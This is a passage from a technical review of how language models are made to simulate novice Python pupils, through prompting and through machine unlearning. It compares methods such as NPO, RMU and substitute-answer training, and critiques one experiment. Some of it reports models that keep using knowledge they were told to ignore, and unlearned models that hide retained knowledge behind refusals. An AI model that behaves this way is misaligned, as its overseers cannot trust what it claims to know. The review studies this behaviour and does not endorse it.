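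Perhaps the later events were just harder to predict. Li and colleagues checked this in two ways. Human forecasters on Metaculus found the two groups of questions about equally hard, with early forecasts that scored 0.232 on the earlier events and 0.243 on the later ones. The researchers also compared two models on the same questions, about events in the last three months of 2024. These came after the training cutoff of GPT-5.1 but, by the researchers' reckoning, before that of DeepSeek-V3.2:

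| Brier score | Events of late 2024 | Events after both cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.136 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.204 | 0.21 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 forecast slightly worse than the other model when neither could know the outcome, but clearly better when only it could have read about the events, even though it had instructions to ignore them. Leaked knowledge explains this well, while a difference in difficulty doesn't, because both models answered the same questions. This comparison covers only two models, but its result matches the pattern across all nine.

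### Direct and indirect questions

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a similar instruction in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* but found that its success depended on the kind of question. They gave DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o an invented cutoff year and counted a success when the answer changed to fit that year.

The researchers wrote 675 questions about facts that had changed, such as who the US president is. The instruction worked on about 82.5% of them, and on about 70.0% of 303 questions about words that were new or had changed meaning. For example, a model with a cutoff around 2010 should define "TikTok" as the sound of a clock, not a video app.

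The last 689 questions were about the consequences of events that the model was supposed to have forgotten. One, with a cutoff in 2018, was about the year of the Tokyo Olympics. The COVID-19 pandemic delayed the games from 2020 to 2021, so a model that didn't know about the pandemic should answer 2020. The instruction worked on only about 19.2% of these questions.

A question about the president mentions the fact the model has to disregard, but the Olympics question doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model has to notice that the answer depends on it. The same problem arises when a model plays a pupil who doesn't know about short-circuit evaluation. The model may fail a question about the rule, as it should. But when the teacher asks for a program that checks the first item of a list, without mentioning the rule, the model may still use it by writing `if marks and marks[0] == 100`. That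 line is safe for an empty list only because Python skips the right side of the `and`.

### What prompting does well

These results don't make prompting useless, and some of the poor ones come from poor prompts. In Xu and colleagues' tests of five model configurations, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, the more capable models generally broke the profile less often. Balog and Bakken found the reverse. The newer of their two Gemini models scored 98.5%, the highest of all, and resembled the children least. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) cites similar work in which strong general models without guidance outscored average students, while weaker ones matched the students only by accident.

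The instructions probably explain the difference. Raphael's profile describes how he subtracts, what he can do and what he says when someone tries to teach him borrowing. A more capable model is better at following such detailed rules. "Act like a fifth-grader" contains no rules to follow, so a more capable model just gives more correct answers. This suggests that prompting will work better as models improve, provided that developers fully describe what the pupil does and doesn't know.

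Developers can also ask a model to predict what a student with a given profile would answer, instead of asking it to be that student. Lu and Wang took this approach in Generative Students, as An and colleagues describe. The predicted answers were correct for 85.2% of questions on components the student had mastered and 11.0% on components the student confused. It makes sense that an expert would do this well, since experienced teachers can often predict their pupils' mistakes.

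Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embracing Imperfection*, took this idea further with 100 real students of Python. They first tried a plain prompt that told the model to act as a student of a given ability from 1 to 5, and it wrote programs that were too good. Their own method works out the student's state before it writes any code:

1. A language model goes through 40 of the student's past exercises, lists the concepts in each, and marks whether the student used them correctly. It combines these into a summary of what the student has mastered, which the researchers call a cognitive prototype.
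2. For a new exercise, the model finds the relevant concepts in the prototype and the past exercise that shares the most of them. From these it predicts whether the student will succeed and, if not, what the mistake will be.
3. The model writes a program with the predicted mistake in it, scores how well the program fits the prediction, and revises it up to three times.

With GPT-4o, the method correctly predicted whether a student would solve an exercise 89% of the time, compared with 55% for the best of the simpler prompts. The gain in accuracy was smaller with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (from 55% to 71%) and almost absent with GPT-3.5 (from 50% to 51%). In a smaller test with 15 students, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94% to 73% when the prompt included two past exercises instead of one.

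Wu and colleagues assume that a student's state doesn't change during the week of the exercises, and their simulated students don't take part in a conversation. The method is therefore better suited to predicting a student's work than to simulating a student whom someone can teach. It also needs 40 past exercises from each student, with notes on the mistakes, so a developer who wants to simulate an invented beginner would have to write the prototype by hand.

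Balog and Bakken's solution was to limit the information the model could use. Their system first extracts a small number of statements from the text, to imitate a child's limited working memory, then answers the questions from those statements alone. This brought the scores considerably closer to the children's. The method works because the information is in the text, so a developer can withhold it. It wouldn't work for knowledge of Python, which is in the model's weights, because no prompt can make that knowledge inaccessible.

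Prompting also works without access to a model's weights, which unlearning requires. Wu and colleagues ran their method on GPT-4o and Claude, whose weights are not public. Most developers can't apply unlearning to the strongest commercial models for this reason. With prompts, a developer can also turn one model into thirty different pupils by writing thirty profiles, and can correct a profile in minutes.

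### Why reasoning models did better in one test and worse in another

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Gao and colleagues found that they were better at staying in role than other models, as one might expect, since they can check each answer against their instructions. On the questions about indirect consequences, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70–72% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about half the time. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which are not reasoning models, succeeded between 12% and 20% of the time.

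Li and colleagues found the opposite. When told to ignore later events, the three reasoning models kept an average Brier score advantage of 0.086 on events they could have read about, compared with 0.064 for the other six models. When the researchers asked all the models to write out their reasoning, the figures were 0.097 and 0.067. These differences are small and come from few models. But both studies included DeepSeek-R1 among their reasoning models, so the choice of models alone is unlikely to explain the conflicting results.

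Gao and colleagues offered two answers, one of which fitted the invented cutoff. A model that reasons about the Olympics can recall that the pandemic delayed them, note that nobody expected this in 2018, and choose 2020. It passes by using the knowledge it is supposed to lack. Li and colleagues instead asked the model for the probability that an uninformed forecaster would have given, so any lean towards what really happened affected the Brier score. Longer reasoning doesn't remove that lean and may produce plausible arguments for it. Li and colleagues suspect that training encourages the lean, because it rewards models both for following instructions and for reaching the correct answer.

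The studies of simulated pupils loosely fit this explanation. Xu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with and without a high level of reasoning. With it, the model broke the profile slightly less often when it saw a question alone and slightly more often in conversation. In Do and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning version of Qwen3-80B corrected its answers at least as often as the ordinary version and was no more selective about the feedback. A reasoning model may therefore convincingly imitate a novice on a quiz but still respond to a useless hint as if it were useful.

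## How unlearning changes a model

Unlearning fine-tunes a model on examples of the material it should no longer know. Ideally, the result would behave like a model whose training text never contained that material, but existing methods only approximate this.

Unlearning methods differ mainly in what replaces the old answer. After unlearning short-circuit evaluation, a model acting as a pupil may write gibberish, decline to answer, guess, or confidently state something false. Gibberish is useless to a student teacher, and each of the other three calls for a different kind of teaching.

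### The forgetting loss and the retention loss

Training works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from what the developer wants. Most unlearning methods add two losses together. Zhao and colleagues write the sum as

L(θ) = L_forget(θ; D_forget) + λ L_retain(θ; D_retain)

where θ stands for the model's weights. D_forget is the forget set, the examples whose knowledge is to go, and D_retain is the retain set, the examples on which performance should stay the same. For a pupil who knows loops but not short-circuit evaluation, the forget set would contain questions about `and`, and the retain set questions about loops. The forgetting loss falls as the old answers disappear. The retention loss rises when the model does worse on the retain set or, in some methods, when its output there drifts away from the base model's.

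The weight λ sets how much retention counts. If λ is zero, nothing protects the model's knowledge of loops. If it is very high, even a little damage to that knowledge outweighs any gain from forgetting, so the model hardly changes.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that raising the retention weight can improve both retention and forgetting, up to a point. They used TOFU, a test with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, and tried to make a model that had learned about all 200 forget 10% of them. Because these authors exist nowhere else, making a never-trained model for comparison requires only fine-tuning on the other 90%. As they raised the weight from 0 to 5, the model's performance on everything else rose steadily. Its resemblance to the never-trained model on the forgotten authors improved until the weight reached about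 2, then got worse. They suspect that retention training preserves the model's ability to form a normal answer, so that it gets the facts wrong in a well-formed sentence, as a never-trained model does.

A weight that suits the start of training may not suit the end, because damage to retained knowledge builds up as forgetting proceeds. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) adjusts the weight during training. It trains on the retain set for several steps before each forgetting step, raises the weight whenever the retention loss exceeds a limit, and lowers it only slowly afterwards. In a test on news articles, it stayed stable through four successive rounds of unlearning, while the strongest competing method collapsed. This stability would help a developer who wants to remove knowledge components one after another.

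### Pushing the right answer down

Ordinary training makes the right answer more probable. Gradient ascent, which researchers were applying to language models by 2022, runs the same procedure backwards on the forget set. Its forgetting loss is the average of

log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the right answer y after the question x.

This loss has no lowest value, so training can always lower it further. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.91, the logarithm is −0.09. At 0.25, the level of a pupil guessing among four options, it is −1.39, and at one in a million it is −13.8. Zhang and colleagues also show, for a simple classifier, that the training steps don't get smaller once the model has stopped giving the old answer. In their experiments with a language model, general performance quickly dropped to zero and the output turned to gibberish,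 which they call catastrophic collapse.

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the unlearning loss rewards gibberish. One of its questions asked which of an invented author's books showed the influence of his father's work as a radiologist. A model never trained on the author made up a plausible title, *The X-Ray of Shadows*, while a collapsed model repeated the word "keen". The researchers scored each reply by its log likelihood under the original model. The made-up title scored −0.9984 and the gibberish −1.5005, so a method that favors the least likely text will favor the gibberish.

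Gradient difference adds a retention loss to gradient ascent. This protects the retain set to some extent, but the forgetting loss still has no floor. Zhang and colleagues' own method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), supplies one. Its forgetting loss is the average of

(2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p is the model's current probability for the right answer, p₀ is the base model's, and β is a setting that the developer chooses. As p approaches zero, the loss approaches zero and can go no lower. The method also pushes less hard as it succeeds. Compared with gradient ascent, the strength of its push is

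2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

With β = 1 and p₀ = 0.91, this is 1 at the start, 0.43 when p is 0.25, and 0.02 when p is 0.01. NPO therefore slows down as p falls, but it doesn't stop at the point where the pupil would be guessing.

On TOFU, NPO with a retention loss was the only method that made a model convincingly forget 10% of the authors while keeping most of its other abilities. Afterwards, the model tended to write fluent sentences with wrong details. The method did worse on a harder task, the biology section of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on this section and found that NPO and its relatives badly damaged the models' general knowledge and often made them produce strings of repeated rare symbols.

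When Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option, these models chose it often, but they chose the fifth option about as often when it read "I like the weather in California". After the researchers shuffled the options, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19% of the time, about the rate expected from random choice. A developer could easily mistake this habit of choosing the fifth option for an ability to recognize when the model doesn't know the answer.

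Low overall accuracy can also hide areas that the model hasn't forgotten. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (2025) describes a Llama model that answered only 16.8% of cybersecurity questions correctly after gradient ascent with a retention loss, but was still proficient in some areas, including one labelled "collection". A simulated pupil like this would have a novice's average score but would be proficient in areas where a novice wouldn't be.

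Toufikuzzaman and colleagues replaced the attack on the right answer with a target level of uncertainty. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when a model is certain of the next word and highest when it considers every word equally likely. For each word, their forgetting loss is

max(0, τ log V − H)

where H is the entropy, V is the number of words or pieces of words the model can choose from, and τ is a fraction between 0 and 1. Once the entropy reaches the target, the loss is exactly zero and the push stops. This solves the problem of overshooting, but the uncertainty covers the whole vocabulary. A beginner who doesn't know what a program prints hesitates between a few plausible outputs.

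### Disturbing the activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced together with WMDP in 2024, ignores the answers and changes the activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it reads. The developer picks one layer of the model and a random direction u, then trains the model to lower

‖M(x_F) − c·u‖² + β‖M(x_R) − M₀(x_R)‖²

as *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) writes it. M(x_F) stands for the activations at that layer when the model reads text from the forget set, and the first term pulls them towards the random direction, with c setting how far. M(x_R) and M₀(x_R) are the activations of the changed and original models on the retain set, and the second term keeps them close together. The weight β does the same job as λ. Later layers then receive meaningless numbers whenever the topic comes up, and normal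 ones otherwise.

The direction must be random but stay the same throughout training. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested this on a relative of RMU. With one fixed direction, accuracy on WMDP fell from 54.4% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With a new direction at every step, the pushes cancelled out and the model failed to forget. Other researchers have refined the push. Adaptive RMU, described in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), scales the push to the size of the original activations. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) disturbs only selected features, because knowledge to forget and knowledge to keep overlap in the activations.

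Gu and colleagues found that RMU was the best existing method for removing some of a model's knowledge without harming the rest. But after unlearning, the model mostly made up answers about the forgotten topic. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of heart risks, an RMU model made up a description. It declined to answer only 1.4% of questions on the forgotten topic, compared with 1.9% before unlearning. Its multiple-choice answers could also change when the researchers asked the same question again.

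One remedy is to train the model afterwards to answer "I don't know". This raised the share of questions it declined at first to 63%, but it declined only 26% both at first and after a follow-up question. Gu and colleagues' own method, ReVa, replaces the random direction with one extracted from the model's activations while it was declining to answer. With ReVa, the model declined 61% of questions at first and 45% both times. When ReVa started from BLUR, a variant of RMU, those figures were 64% and 63%. A model that keeps declining is a stable pupil, which Song and colleagues want, but it gives the student teaching it no mistaken ideas to diagnose.

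### Rewarding answers that a judge accepts

A different family lets the model write its own answers and rewards the acceptable ones. Zhao and colleagues used it to suppress recall of well-known algorithms. In each round, the model writes several answers to a question about the algorithm. A second language model, the judge, decides whether each answer reveals the algorithm and whether it is readable. An answer earns 1 if it is readable and reveals nothing, and 0 otherwise. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

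A = (r − r̄) / σ

where r is the answer's reward, r̄ is the average reward in the group, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers earn 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The two good answers have an advantage of about 1.7 and the other six about −0.6.

At first, nearly every answer reveals the algorithm. Every reward is then zero, so every advantage is zero and the model has nothing to learn from. Zhao and colleagues therefore began with ordinary fine-tuning on examples of declining to answer, so that some answers would earn a reward. By the end, on average, the three models revealed nothing in 90% to 96% of their answers to test questions about the algorithms.

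The readability condition rules out the gibberish that gradient ascent produces. Lu and colleagues get a similar effect with a classifier that estimates whose data an answer came from. Its score for the author to be forgotten was 0.9998 for the original model's answer about the radiologist's son, 0.28 for the gibberish, and 0.006 for the title that the never-trained model invented. Rewarding low scores therefore favours the invented title. But the classifier needs training text with known owners, so it suits fictional authors better than a subject that thousands of websites explain.

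The weakness of this approach for simulating a novice is that a model can get full marks by declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues included only questions about the concept in the forget set, leaving out programming tasks so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse them. Their judge also doesn't check whether a wrong answer is one a beginner would give, which it would need to do if the aim were to simulate a pupil who makes believable errors.

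### Substituting another person's life

Developers can also choose the new answer themselves. Eldan and Russinovich did this in 2023 to make a model forget Harry Potter. They replaced his name in a passage with an ordinary one, such as Jon, which made the base model unlikely to bring up Hogwarts. They recorded what the base model predicted next, then trained the model to predict the same words after the original passage.

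*Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains why this works and how to improve it. Its standard example is the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach. The aim is for the model to forget the facts of his life but keep what the same documents say about other things, such as the location of Rantzau, the town where he was born. Song and colleagues adapted Liu and Zhang's method for the Python novice.

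Let X be the text so far, Y the next word, and E the facts of Wattenbach's life. If X is "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in 1819 in the town of", then Y is "Rantzau". E influences both X and Y, because the year and the town both come from his life story. A common cause like this is called a confounder, and it creates a connection between X and Y that X alone doesn't account for. Forgetting Wattenbach means removing that part of the connection and keeping the part that comes from the text itself, such as the expectation that a town's name will follow "the town of".

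Statisticians write do(X = x) for setting X to a value by hand, so that nothing else influences it. A standard result in causal inference, which Liu and colleagues take from Judea Pearl, gives the distribution of Y in that case:

p(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_e p(Y | X = x, E = e) p(E = e)

The sum runs over every life e that Wattenbach might have had. Each term multiplies the probability of the next word given that life by how common such a life is, regardless of what the text says. An ordinary conditional probability would instead weight each life by p(E = e | X = x), so reading "1819" would favour lives that began in 1819.

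The base model can supply only one term of this sum, the one for Wattenbach's real life. Liu and colleagues estimate the others by borrowing the lives of other people:

1. They replace Wattenbach's name in the text with another, such as Paul Marston.
2. They run the base model on the changed text, with an instruction to complete a passage about Marston, and record the probability of each possible next word. The instruction matters because the text may still contain facts about Wattenbach that conflict with the new name.
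3. Wherever the model expects Marston's name, they move that probability back to Wattenbach's.

Eldan and Russinovich's method had no third step, and without it a model can answer about the substitute instead of the person in the question. When Liu and colleagues left the step out and substituted Donald Trump for the actress Dany Robin, the model answered a question about her birth name with his.

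They repeat the procedure with 20 names and take a simple average of the model's predictions as the target distribution, also called the teacher distribution. Suppose there were only three names, and the model predicted Hamburg for one, Boston for another and Seville for the third. The average would give each town about a third of the probability.

Finally, they train the model to match the target by lowering the KL divergence between the two:

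KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

Here p is the target and q is the model's distribution. KL divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio p/q for each outcome and averages these logarithms, weighting each outcome by its probability under the target. It is zero when the two distributions match and large when the model gives a very low probability to an outcome that is likely under the target.

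The original version needs no retain set, since the target changes only what depends on Wattenbach. Some of its replies, and those of other methods, to a question about the professions of Benedetto Varchi, a humanist, historian and poet, show how different the results can be:

| Method | Reply |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | The letter V, repeated |
| NPO | A passage about Pope Benedict XVI |
| One substitute name | A Swiss-Italian physician, naturalist and philosopher |
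| Twenty substitute names | No information on anyone of that name |

With twenty names, the model responded to over 90% of questions about the forgotten people by indicating that it had no information, although nobody had trained it to do so. As the average gets flatter, no particular fact remains likely, and general replies such as "I don't know" become the most likely. With one name, the model made up more answers, especially when it had only two people to forget.

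But a model trained on one name came closer to a never-trained model on TOFU. Never-trained models tend to favour particular wrong answers, while a model trained on many names assigns about equal probability to the right answer and its alternatives. So a method can produce one of two different results, either a model close to a never-trained one or a model that acts like a pupil who admits ignorance.

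A fixed refusal is a simpler substitute. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) train a model to answer "No idea" and argue against using KL divergence to do this. A base model gives those words a very low probability, say 0.001 for the first. KL divergence therefore pushes the model towards them with a strength of 1.998, out of a maximum of 2, while the retention loss doesn't push back because the model hasn't changed yet. In their experiments, the model's general quality never recovered from the early damage. They instead use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and has an upper limit. Its initial push is only 0.007, and it grows as the refusal becomes more likely.

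A refusal may also hide knowledge that the model still has. Gu and colleagues found that a leading method of this kind made a model say "I don't know" in conversation, but the model still chose the right answers in a multiple-choice test.

### From a life to a rule of Python

Liu and colleagues' derivation assumes that everything except the forgotten subject stays as it is. That assumption is much weaker for rules of programming than for Wattenbach, who could have come from almost any town without much else in the world being different. If Python evaluated both sides of `and`, a great deal of existing code would stop working, including examples in lessons on lists and loops.

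There is also no Paul Marston for short-circuit evaluation, no lesser-known rule whose name a developer could put in its place. Song and colleagues replaced each correct answer with three plausible wrong ones instead. This keeps the idea of averaging over substitutes, but it changes what the average represents, as the earlier question about `and` shows. The list is empty, so the program prints "carry on" (A). The other options are an IndexError (B), "perfect start" (C) and a TypeError (D). With invented probabilities, four different pupils might look like this:

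| | A (right) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Ignorant guesser | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Target built from three wrong answers | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pupil who believes both sides always run | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Training begins with a KL divergence of 2.41 between the target and the base model. Probability then moves from A to the other three options in equal amounts. When A has fallen to 0.25, the pupil's answer probabilities match the guesser's, but the divergence is still 0.29. Training therefore continues, and the divergence reaches zero only when the pupil never chooses A. The forgetting loss does not keep the pupil at the guesser's level, though the pupil may stay near it if training stops early or the retention loss holds it back.

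A pupil that matched the target score of zero would give away the right answer by never choosing it. Suppose the answer to a question is A, and someone who knows no Python asks the pupil that question ten times. There is a 95% chance that the pupil will choose B, C and D at least once each, which leaves A as the only option it never chooses. Its score of zero therefore contains as much information about the right answer as a perfect score does, whereas a pupil that guessed at random would reveal nothing, however many times it was asked.

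*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, ranks the four options in each multiple-choice question by the probability the model gives them. It counts how often the correct option comes first and how often it comes last. A model that has forgotten the answer should put it in each of these places about a quarter of the time.

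New questions are a stricter test than the ones used in training. A model can learn to avoid option A on a training question by memorising that question, without keeping any knowledge of the rule. To reliably avoid the right option on questions it has never seen, it needs either some way to identify that option or a false rule that regularly leads it to a different one.

### When wrong answers produce ignorance

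Excluding the true answer matters much less for Wattenbach's birthplace than for a question with four options. If he might have come from any of 1,000 equally likely towns, excluding the real one removes 0.1 percentage points of probability, compared with 25 points for four equally likely options. Liu and colleagues' formula doesn't exclude the truth anyway. The real town, Rantzau, keeps the probability it would have for a stranger, and a substitute who happened to come from there would count too.

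Training a model on substitute answers should produce something like ignorance if there are many substitutes, they aren't chosen for being wrong, and they include the right answer as often as chance would. For a four-option question, the model would be trained to give each option a probability of 0.25.

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, trained models towards just such a flat target. They wrote 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions about each person to forget, and didn't need to know the right answers. They compared the result with a version of Liu and colleagues' method, which they regard as obfuscation because it adds false connections and leaves the true one in place. On new questions with five options, where guessing gives 20%, the results were:

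| | Accuracy | Entropy (maximum 1.61) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.3% | 0.18 |
| Substitute method | 36.7% | 1.10 |
| Flat target | 18.9% | 1.61 |

The substitute method left the model scoring above chance, but the model also favoured the false answers it was trained on, giving them an average probability of 0.29. The method also made the model answer yes to every yes-or-no question about the forgotten person, whether or not yes was correct.

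The flat target did much better, though not perfectly. When forced to answer yes or no, the model said yes to 78% of the true statements and to between 58% and 66% of the false ones. Only 23 statements were true, so the difference may be partly chance. Sun and colleagues also note that a name can suggest a nationality, which would make guessing easier. The flat target also reduced accuracy on related questions that the model should still have answered, from 76.7% to 63.2%, compared with 73.1% for the substitute method. A model acting as a Python pupil would be harder to teach if it lost that much accuracy on loops and lists.

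Sun and colleagues see no sharp boundary between the two approaches. They argue that with enough different substitutes, removing the true connection becomes easier for the model than memorising all the false ones. This fits the difference Liu and colleagues found between using one name and using twenty.

A model acquires false beliefs under the opposite conditions. If it sees the same wrong answer every time, it can learn that answer as a fact, as happened when training with a single substitute name led a model to describe a poet as a physician. Gu and colleagues count such inventions as dishonest, which is reasonable for a model that people consult about medicines. But the developer of a simulated pupil may want them, provided they are consistent with one another.

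Three unrelated wrong answers to each question don't teach the model one consistent idea that would lead to B in one program and a division error in another. To teach the misconception about `and`, a developer would have to choose one wrong answer per question, always the one that evaluating both sides would produce. The training would also need to include questions such as `3 > 5 and 2 > 1` with their right answers unchanged, because the misconception leads to those answers too.

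## An experiment that made a Python novice by unlearning

Song and colleagues tested substitute answers on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a fairly small language model with about seven billion weights, which anyone can download and modify. They trained it on wrong answers to Python questions, measured how far its score fell, and then tried two ways of reteaching the material. Both the pupil and the teacher were language models.

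### The questions and how the researchers divided them

The experiment used 2,074 multiple-choice questions on 22 Python concepts, such as functions, operators, data types and lists. Each question had a concept label and an explanation of the right answer. The researchers took questions from three programming websites, Sanfoundry, GeeksforGeeks and PyNative. The sites had few questions on some concepts and repeated the same style of question on others, so the researchers had ChatGPT-5.1 write more. They removed duplicates from the website questions and checked that the generated ones had complete options and consistent answers.

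They then ranked the concepts by number of questions. The top 16 became the targets for unlearning, and the other six were to stay. The questions went to three uses:

| Concepts | Questions | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 16 target concepts | 903 | Forget set |
| 16 target concepts | 190 | Retain set |
| 6 other concepts | 251 | Retain set |
| 16 target concepts | 730 | Test |

The forget set grew in steps from 10% to 50% of the questions on the target concepts. The model unlearned roughly 180 questions at 10% and all 903 at 50%. These percentages don't measure how much Python the model lost.

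All 251 questions on the six other concepts went into the retain set, which left none for the test. Song and colleagues therefore report no accuracy on the concepts the model was supposed to keep. This is a serious gap, because a lower score on the target concepts could mean that the model lost those concepts, or that it got worse at Python in general or at answering multiple-choice questions. Liu and colleagues, whose method the experiment adapts, checked for this kind of damage. When they made a model forget 100 people, they asked it 1,826 questions about other things linked to those people's Wikipedia pages and 493 about unrelated celebrities. The model kept most, but not all, of this knowledge.

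The retain set also included 190 questions on the target concepts, which the researchers added so that the model would keep a minimum of knowledge about them. Training therefore pushed the model away from the right answers on some questions about lists and towards them on others. This may be one reason its scores stayed well above chance.

The choice of concepts to remove is odd for simulating a beginner. Song and colleagues chose the concepts with the most questions, to remove "canonical topics" that dominate the dataset. A human beginner usually learns the canonical topics first and the rarer ones later, so a pupil who had lost the 16 common concepts and kept the six rare ones would not resemble a typical beginner. The experiment also removed all 16 together, so it didn't try to simulate a pupil who understands loops and lists but has yet to learn exception handling, which is the kind a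 student teacher would find most useful.

### Training on three wrong answers

The researchers trained the model towards three wrong answers per question and added a retention loss, with a weight of 1, to preserve its performance on the retain set. They used LoRA with r = 8 and α = 32, which adds a small learned correction, multiplied by four (α/r), to the original weights.

This was simpler than Liu and colleagues' method, which used 20 substitutes and a separate instruction for each.

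The subject matter was also much harder to isolate. Liu and colleagues, who invented the method, chose only people whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 2,000 views a month. They considered it impractical to remove facts about famous people without damaging the model, because those facts appear in many documents and connect to many other facts. Python's lists and functions are at least as well documented as a celebrity's life, and most other topics in the language depend on them.

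Training made 20 passes through the data, in batches of eight questions. If each pass covered the forget set once, training took about 450 steps at the 10% level and about 2,260 at the 50% level. The 50% model was therefore trained on wrong answers to more questions, but also for about five times as many steps, and either difference could have lowered its score. Training at every level for the same number of steps would separate the two effects.

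### The fall in accuracy

The base model answered about 85% of the test questions correctly. After unlearning at the 10% level, accuracy was about 75%, and it kept falling as the level rose, to below 50% at the 40% and 50% levels.

The researchers ran the experiment with five random seeds, numbers that fix the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. The fall is far too large to be explained by the choice of test questions, since 730 questions give a margin of error of less than 4 percentage points. None of the test questions were in the forget set, so the model must have learned something more general than to miss the particular questions it had trained on. This is the experiment's most solid result, but some of the generality may be superficial, because the researchers describe some of the website questions as repetitive, and removing exact duplicates leaves close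 variants in place.

Song and colleagues note that the base model's accuracy stayed level while the unlearned model's fell, and conclude that unlearning caused the drop. The conclusion is right, but the base model's steady accuracy adds little support for it, because the same unmodified model was used at every unlearning level. A more informative comparison would be a model given the same amount of fine-tuning on something unrelated to Python. If its accuracy also fell, fine-tuning itself would explain part of the drop.

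The scores also leave open how much the model still knew. Suppose that a pupil knows the answers to a share k of four-option questions and guesses the rest. Its expected accuracy is

k + (1 − k)/4

By this formula, the base model could answer 80% of the questions without guessing, and a model that scores 50% can still answer a third of them without guessing. But the training target gave the right answer zero probability, so the model may have learned to avoid right answers instead of guessing. If it avoided them wherever the unlearning had worked, a score of 50% would mean that it could still answer half the questions. These two kinds of pupil would need different teaching, even though their accuracy is the same. Accuracy for each concept might help to distinguish them, but the paper reports only the overall figure.

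The researchers also measured F1, which combines precision (how often the model is right when it gives a certain answer) with recall (how often it gives that answer when it should). The base model's F1 was about 0.77, and the unlearned model's fell steadily as the unlearning level rose. After relearning, F1 remained further below the base model's level than accuracy did, and Song and colleagues suggest that "deeper conceptual inconsistencies persist". The gap may instead reflect a bias toward certain option letters. F1 on a multiple-choice test usually treats each letter as a category, so a model that chooses B too often will have a low F1 however well it understands Python.

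### Relearning from the answers

One way to restore the knowledge was to fine-tune the model on the same questions it had unlearned, with their right answers. A model that had unlearned 180 questions, for example, was trained again on those 180. This training used nothing from the retain set.

The loss covered only the words of the answer, so the model was not being trained to predict the question. Song and colleagues go too far in arguing from this that any improvement reflects the return of the knowledge itself, not familiarity with the format. The unlearning had trained the model to give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and training it to give right ones could undo that without teaching it any Python, even with the question left out of the loss.

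Relearning raised accuracy at every level but never fully restored the base model's score, a recovery the researchers describe as "measurable yet incomplete". The remaining gap was wider at the 30% to 50% levels, even though those models had more questions to relearn from.

The missing part isn't necessarily gone for good. The paper gives the training length for unlearning but not for relearning, and longer relearning might have closed more of the gap. The heavier unlearning may also have damaged abilities that training on a list of right answers can't repair, such as reading a program carefully.

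The recovered part isn't necessarily new learning, either. Song and colleagues use the recovery to judge both how thorough the unlearning was and how well the model can relearn. A single score can't measure both, because a large recovery could come from a model that learns quickly or from one whose knowledge was only suppressed. The cause is harder to identify because the base model had no training on the 903 questions. Fine-tuning it on the same answers would have shown how much this training helps a model that hasn't unlearned anything.

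### Relearning from a coach

The other way of restoring the knowledge looks more like teaching. It involves three roles, a pupil, a judge and a coach, and works as follows:

1. The unlearned model, as the pupil, answers a multiple-choice question and explains its choice.
2. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger language model, rewrites the pupil's reply to improve its grammar and tone while keeping the meaning as close as possible to the original.
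3. The judge scores both the answer and the explanation.
4. If the pupil hasn't fully mastered the question, the coach, also DeepSeek-V3.2, explains what was wrong.
5. The researchers fine-tune the pupil on the conversation and the coach's feedback, again with LoRA.
6. The pupil tries the same question again.

Step 5 trains the pupil on the explanations, which changes its weights. A student who taught this pupil would therefore be writing its training data. With in-context teaching, a pupil learns only from the conversation.

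Song and colleagues report that coaching improved accuracy at every level and gave steadier gains than training on the answers, especially at the 10% to 30% levels. F1 was also consistently higher with coaching. They suggest that feedback helps the pupil rebuild the links between concepts, whereas training on answers may only help it memorise those answers.

That is plausible, but the two kinds of relearning differ in more than the presence of a teacher. An answer is a few words long, while a conversation with the coach may contain several paragraphs about the concept, written by a stronger model. The coached pupil also attempted questions repeatedly, with more training between attempts. The dataset contained a written explanation for every question, so the researchers could have fine-tuned another copy of the model on those explanations without any conversation. If that copy had done as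 well as the coached pupil, the benefit would have come from the explanations rather than the interaction.

The paper also doesn't report which questions the coach taught from, or how many. This matters because a pupil that retries a question after the coach explains the right answer can succeed by remembering which option was right. Only success on different questions would show that it understood the explanation.

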